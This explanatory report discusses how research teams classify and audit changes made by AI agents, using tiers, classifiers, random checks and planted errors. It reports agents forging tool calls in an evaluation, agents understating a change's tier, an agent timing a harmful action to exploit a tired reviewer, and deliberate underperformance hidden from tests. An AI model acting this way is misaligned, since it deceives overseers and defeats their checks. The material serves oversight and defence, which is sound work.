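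Suppose an agent mislabels the tiers of 200 changes, half of them to exclusion rules and half to prompt wording. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors on exclusion rules but only 10% of those on wording. Suppose also that training reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad labels on exclusion rules | 100 | 10 |
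| Bad labels on wording | 100 | 90 |
| Caught | 100 | 18 |
| Missed | 100 | 82 |

The number of bad labels that reviewers miss has fallen by only 18%, from about 100 to 82. The number they catch has fallen by 82%, from about 100 to 18, which makes the agent appear to have improved more than it has. Because the reviewers' catch rate fell from 50% to 18%, a team that relied on the old rate would expect about 18 missed labels instead of 82.

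Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model's honesty might choose a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. That could invalidate the result, but a reviewer would normally treat a file name as trivial. The agent might do the same and put the change in the lowest tier without meaning to mislead anyone.

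The paper argues its case without measuring how much review changes the errors that remain, and it acknowledges that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The concern is strongest for conclusions that people can't readily verify, and weaker for a parser fix that someone can test on saved replies. The argument applies to a tier scheme only if reviewers' decisions feed back into training, or if a team repeatedly adjusts its agents and prompts until reviewers stop objecting.

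### How well documented is deliberate gaming?

Almost nobody has documented an agent deliberately choosing too low a tier in real research, and none of the studies above gave agents a set of tiers and measured whether they did this.

Some evidence from real research points the other way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers reviewed the raw model calls and all the code from two projects and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. This is a good reason not to assume bad intent, but two projects can't rule out an uncommon problem. If one project in ten contained deliberate concealment, two projects chosen at random would both be free of it 81% of the time.

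Agents have tampered with records during a cybersecurity evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to beat the evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of forged tool calls, and the agents expected the scorer to inspect those transcripts. The incident shows that agents will sometimes falsify the record a reviewer would rely on, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary research.

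The lack of documented cases of deliberate understatement doesn't show whether it is rare, because successful concealment leaves little evidence and few research agents have worked under tiers they could exploit. Teams still have reason to check an agent's labels, since misleading reports are common even when agents have no evident plan to deceive. If a team finds that an agent knowingly played down a change, it should review that change first, because intent can be evidence of materiality, as it can with small deliberate misstatements in financial accounts.

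## Who classifies, and how the classification is checked

A team can assign a change to a tier using the agent that proposes it, a set of fixed rules, a second AI model, a person, or a combination of these. The options have different drawbacks and lead to different kinds of mistakes.

### Four ways to assign a tier

Letting the agent label its own change costs almost nothing, and the agent may be the only one that knows why it made the change. The weak point is that it may benefit from a low label, as the previous section explained. US research rules address a similar conflict among human investigators. Some studies are exempt from the main federal rules on research with people, and OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* recommend that investigators not have the authority to decide alone that their own study is exempt. (OHRP is the research-protection office of the US health department.)

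Fixed rules classify a change using the actual difference between the old and new files, without relying on the agent's description, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. For example, a rule might send every edit to the exclusion code to a person. Rules take little compute to run, but they catch only the kinds of change that someone thought to write a rule for.

Dong tested this limit on reports of scientific calculations, making a clean report and a faulty one from each of 74 correct programs. In 49 of the faulty items, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. Fixed checks flagged all 49 inconsistent items and none of the 25 consistent ones. An AI auditor from a different company flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. But it also flagged 12 of the 74 clean items,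 while the fixed checks flagged none.

Rules that let changes through need more care than rules that stop them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how hard they are to undo. It warns that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, isn't guaranteed to leave the data unchanged. A rule for the log-only tier should therefore describe a narrow kind of safe change, not just check that alarming words are absent.

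A second model can read a change in context, which takes one more model call. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code to decide which actions can go ahead without a person's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The designers removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When the designers put the explanations and tool output back, the classifier did worse.

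The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A similar mistake in an experiment would be to treat "clean up the data" as permission for a new exclusion rule.

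A person can notice problems that no rule covers, but is much slower and gets tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused an agent's commands during coding work. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

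Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a scientist who was might be more careful. People also seem to think harder about larger decisions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. Users may reject a plan only because they wanted something else, but the gap suggests that people are more useful for judging a few whole changes than a long series of commands.

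| Who assigns the tier | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The proposing agent | Almost nothing | May benefit from a low label |
| Fixed rules | Time to write and update them | Miss whatever nobody foresaw |
| A second model | A model call for each change | Misjudges what the team authorized, and sometimes objects to sound work |
| A person | Perhaps 20 minutes for each change | Gets tired and approves by habit |

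A team can run the rules and the second model on every change and use the higher of the two tiers. A person then reviews only the changes classified as a hold or a stop.

### Labels that can only raise a tier

The agent's own label can be useful if it can raise a change's tier but never lower it. In an invented example, 5% of an agent's changes are material, and the agent labels 60% of those and 98% of the immaterial ones "minor". The chance that a change is material then falls only from 5% to about 3% when the label is "minor", but rises to about 51% when the label is "material". The "minor" label is weak evidence because the agent gives it to almost everything. An agent rarely gains by asking for a delay, so its "material" label is much stronger evidence.

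Clinical trials have a similar rule for side effects. When a patient in a drug trial becomes ill, the investigator judges whether the drug caused it. According to the UK's Clinical Trials Toolkit, the illness counts as a reaction to the drug if either the investigator or the sponsor considers a causal link reasonable, so the sponsor can upgrade the investigator's judgment but can't downgrade it. This makes sense because the sponsor often has a financial interest in the drug looking safe, which makes it more believable when it reports a possible reaction than when it rules one out.

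This rule discards some good information, because an agent may be right that a large rewrite is harmless. The agent can still get the rewrite into a lower tier with evidence that doesn't depend on its word. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a team can treat a file edit as reversible if the system confirms, before the edit goes ahead, that a copy has been saved. Otherwise the edit stays in its higher class. For an experiment, a program outside the agent's control could run the old and new code on pilot data and lower the tier only if the outputs match.

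### Unclear cases and the risk of flooding reviewers

Changes that don't fit any rule should go in the higher tier. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, and a material change that nobody notices leads to 40 hours of repeated work. If the reviewer would catch the problem, the review is worth the time whenever the chance of a problem is above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. If the reviewer would catch it only half the time, the threshold is 1 in 60. Most unclear changes are probably riskier than that. Waghmare and Sufi likewise put any action their system doesn't recognize in the top class.

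The objection to always taking the higher rating is that it will flood reviewers. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the scheme's draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, 67 went up and six went down. The rule would therefore have raised 45% of them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sends all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when it sends only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it isn't evidence of how quickly real people do.

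An agent could exploit that fatigue. Suppose it takes 50 harmless actions before a harmful one, and a cautious filter sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer. The reviewer reads 44 harmless actions before reaching the harmful one, and then has only about a 60% chance of catching it. With a filter that sends 26%, the reviewer reads only 13 first and is still fresh.

This is a good argument against sending everything to a person, but unclear changes needn't be a large share. If 20 of the 400 changes in the earlier invented week were unclear, reviewing them would add about seven hours. Some would fall between the log and notify tiers and need only a notice. The team can also turn each decision into a rule, so that the same kind of change is clear next time. If the queue still grows, the team can slow the agent down instead of lowering the tiers, which also makes flooding the queue less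 useful to the agent.

Raising the tier in a narrow set of cases can add few approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under a rule that moves an action to the top class if the agent has already read data and the action could send data to an unapproved destination. This rule stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while a simpler rule based only on whether an action reads or writes stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the new rule made only nine more approval requests than the simpler one, though each made about 1,900. The 11 additional attacks were all stopped by treating web visits as possible leaks, so other rules for raising the tier might do worse.

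### Random checks of the low tier

People rarely look at log-only changes, so a team needs random checks to learn how many belong in a higher tier. Suppose an agent has logged 1,000 changes and 10 are misplaced. If a person checks 50 at random, each misplaced change has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The person has about a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 60% chance of finding none.

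A clean sample is therefore only mildly reassuring. If 6% of changes were misclassified, a sample of 50 would still be clean almost 5% of the time. In the table, an error rate counts as plausible if it would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time.

| Changes checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 | Highest plausible error rate if the sample is clean | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
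| 30 | 26% | 9% | 10 |
| 50 | 40% | 6% | 17 |
| 100 | 65% | 3% | 33 |
| 260 | 95% | 1% | 87 |

These figures assume that the person recognizes every misplaced change. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding at least one in 50 checks falls from 40% to about 22%.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find and summarize studies of how people work with AI, shows the limits of checking a small sample. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each of three steps, as what they call a sanity check. A separate audit agent checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but nearly one paper in ten could still contain such an error. At another step, the audit agent disagreed with 17% of decisions only because it couldn't open those papers, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the original label was wrong.

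A team can find more mistakes by concentrating its checks where they are likely. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes touch the code that scores or excludes data, and eight of the 10 misplaced changes are among them. If the team uses 40 of its 50 checks on changes picked at random from that group, it will find at least one misplaced change about 99% of the time. It should use the other ten on the remaining 900 changes, since otherwise it would never learn about mistakes there.

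*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a study of financial fraud, shows why targeted checks can't replace random ones. An AI agent investigated 60 cases that a conventional classifier had already judged. It reversed the classifier's verdict in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, often with a coherent explanation. The researchers then tried a rule that sends a case to a person if the agent contradicts a confident verdict or asks for help. The rule selected two cases, both of which the agent had gotten wrong, but left at least four of the six bad reversals unreviewed. It may do worse on new cases, because the researchers designed it after seeing where the agent had failed. Checking a few unselected cases at random would show how many errors such a rule misses.

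After the agent has committed its labels, a team should draw its sample using random numbers the agent can't predict. The team should finish the checks before publishing, while it can still repair the study.

### When checks deter an agent

Checks might also discourage false labels. Let *g* be the agent's gain from understating a change, *p* the chance that someone checks it, *d* the chance that a check exposes the false label, and *F* the penalty. Understating the change brings in *g* and costs *p* × *d* × *F* on average, so honesty pays better when:

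*p* × *d* × *F* > *g*

In the earlier example, an agent saved eight half-hour training runs by avoiding a hold and had at most 96 runs to lose. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, the team would have to check more than 1 in 12 logged changes (8 ÷ 96), even if every check exposed the false label. If half the checks missed it, the team would have to check more than 1 in 6. With 1,000 logged changes, that is at least 167 checks, or about 56 hours. Reducing the gain by stopping the agent's clock during a hold, as the previous section suggested, would take less time.

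The condition makes most sense for an actor such as a company, which can keep a record of a fine and act to avoid another. A research agent often starts a run with no memory of the last one. It has no money to lose and may have no information about how often anyone checks its labels.

Penalties can still affect an agent through training. If the developer lowers an agent's score each time a check exposes a false label, understating a change gains the agent *g* − *p* × *d* × *F* on average. When that figure is negative, training will tend to discourage the habit, whether or not the agent understands the penalty. But many teams use a model they can't retrain. This training can also leave in place the false labels that checks miss, as in the earlier example of 200 mislabeled changes. Warning the agent about audits may not deter it much either, judging by the cheating coding agents described earlier.

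If a penalty affects neither the agent's behavior nor its training, *F* is effectively zero and no amount of checking will deter the agent. Checks are still useful because they find mistakes and show how common those mistakes are. After finding a false label, the team can require sign-off for all changes of that kind, which works whether or not the agent responds to penalties.

### Planted errors

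A team can estimate *d*, the chance that a check exposes a false label, by planting errors. Someone adds a material change labeled "minor" to the changes awaiting a check and records whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's test used one planted error per person. It changed only the text on the tester's screen, so the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. A change planted in an experiment likewise belongs in a separate copy of the code, where it can't affect the real results.

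A few planted changes give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer notices eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 60 planted changes, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, but they would take 20 hours at 20 minutes each. A small team could combine results from several reviewers or several months. If its reviewers notice 80% of planted changes and find four changes in the wrong tier in a random sample, the sample probably contained about five.

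If the planted changes are obvious, reviewers will look better than they are. Good ones can come from real mistakes, such as the faster attention code that corrupts training. Reviewers should know that some changes are planted, but not which ones. Knowing this may also help them stay alert, because there is something to find.

Teams also need to check apparent false alarms. In Dong's study of scientific results, the auditor raised 12 objections to items meant to be clean, and eight were correct because the items contained unintended defects. Counting all 12 as mistakes would have tripled the auditor's false-alarm count.

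### What tests can't show about an agent

A team can also test the agent by asking it to label changes whose correct tier the team already knows. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on what such tests can show. The theory describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart, and assumes that the agent must reply the same way to any two inputs it can't distinguish.

Testing can expose an agent that overstates its ability to distinguish two inputs, but not one that understates it. An agent that can't distinguish the inputs will give both the same reply, and an evaluator who knows that they need different replies will notice. An agent that can distinguish them but claims it can't only has to answer as an agent without that ability would, so no test of its behavior can refute the claim.

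A reviewer can still refute a false "minor" label. Suppose an agent makes the earlier change from "> 7" to ">= 7" and calls it minor. The reviewer can test that label by running both versions. Mahran's result applies to the agent's claim that it didn't realize the edit mattered. An agent that did realize could respond to every test exactly as an ignorant one would, so tests of behavior alone can't show whether it was hiding something. Similarly, an agent that consistently labels planted changes correctly can evidently recognize that kind of change, but one that mislabels them may still be able to recognize them.

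The proof shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not that agents attempt it or would do it well. It assumes that an agent carries no memory from one test to the next. The result doesn't cover methods that alter the model. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues in which adding noise to the weights of models that were underperforming on purpose raised their scores.

Mahran shows that if a reviewer compares the agent's account with sources the agent can't influence, the agent can hide only what all those sources miss. For example, a reviewer can use the system's log to refute an agent's claim that it hadn't seen any results, but only if the log covers every place where scores appeared. Asking the agent for a longer explanation won't help, because the agent controls that too.

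By the same reasoning, adding another monitor helps only if it can detect something the existing ones can't. Repeated readings by the same model do catch more faults in practice, because its answers vary. In Dong's study of general-purpose code, one reading by the auditor flagged 10.7% of faulty programs on average, while eight readings together flagged 30.0%. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of correct programs.

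### Reviewing the log for patterns

Some problems only show up when a reviewer compares many changes. Suppose an agent asked for sign-off on 20 of its 200 changes before results were visible, but only two of the next 200. It may have made fewer important changes late in the study, but it may also have become less willing to have its changes reviewed, so the team should check more of the later ones. A reviewer can also look for kinds of change that the agent calls minor but the second model repeatedly moves to a higher tier.

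The sorting rules need the same review, because an exemption can cover more than people intended. In Anthropic's data, 5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule allowing any command. Another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores these broad rules so the commands still reach its classifier.

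A protocol can develop a similar gap. Suppose it puts all edits to helper scripts in the log-only tier, and the agent later moves the exclusion code into a helper script. The agent can then edit the exclusion rules without human sign-off. To find such gaps, the team can count how many changes each rule has let through and read a few from the rules that let through the most. The best time to do this is before anyone opens the main results, when the team can still tighten a rule without knowing how that will affect the finding.
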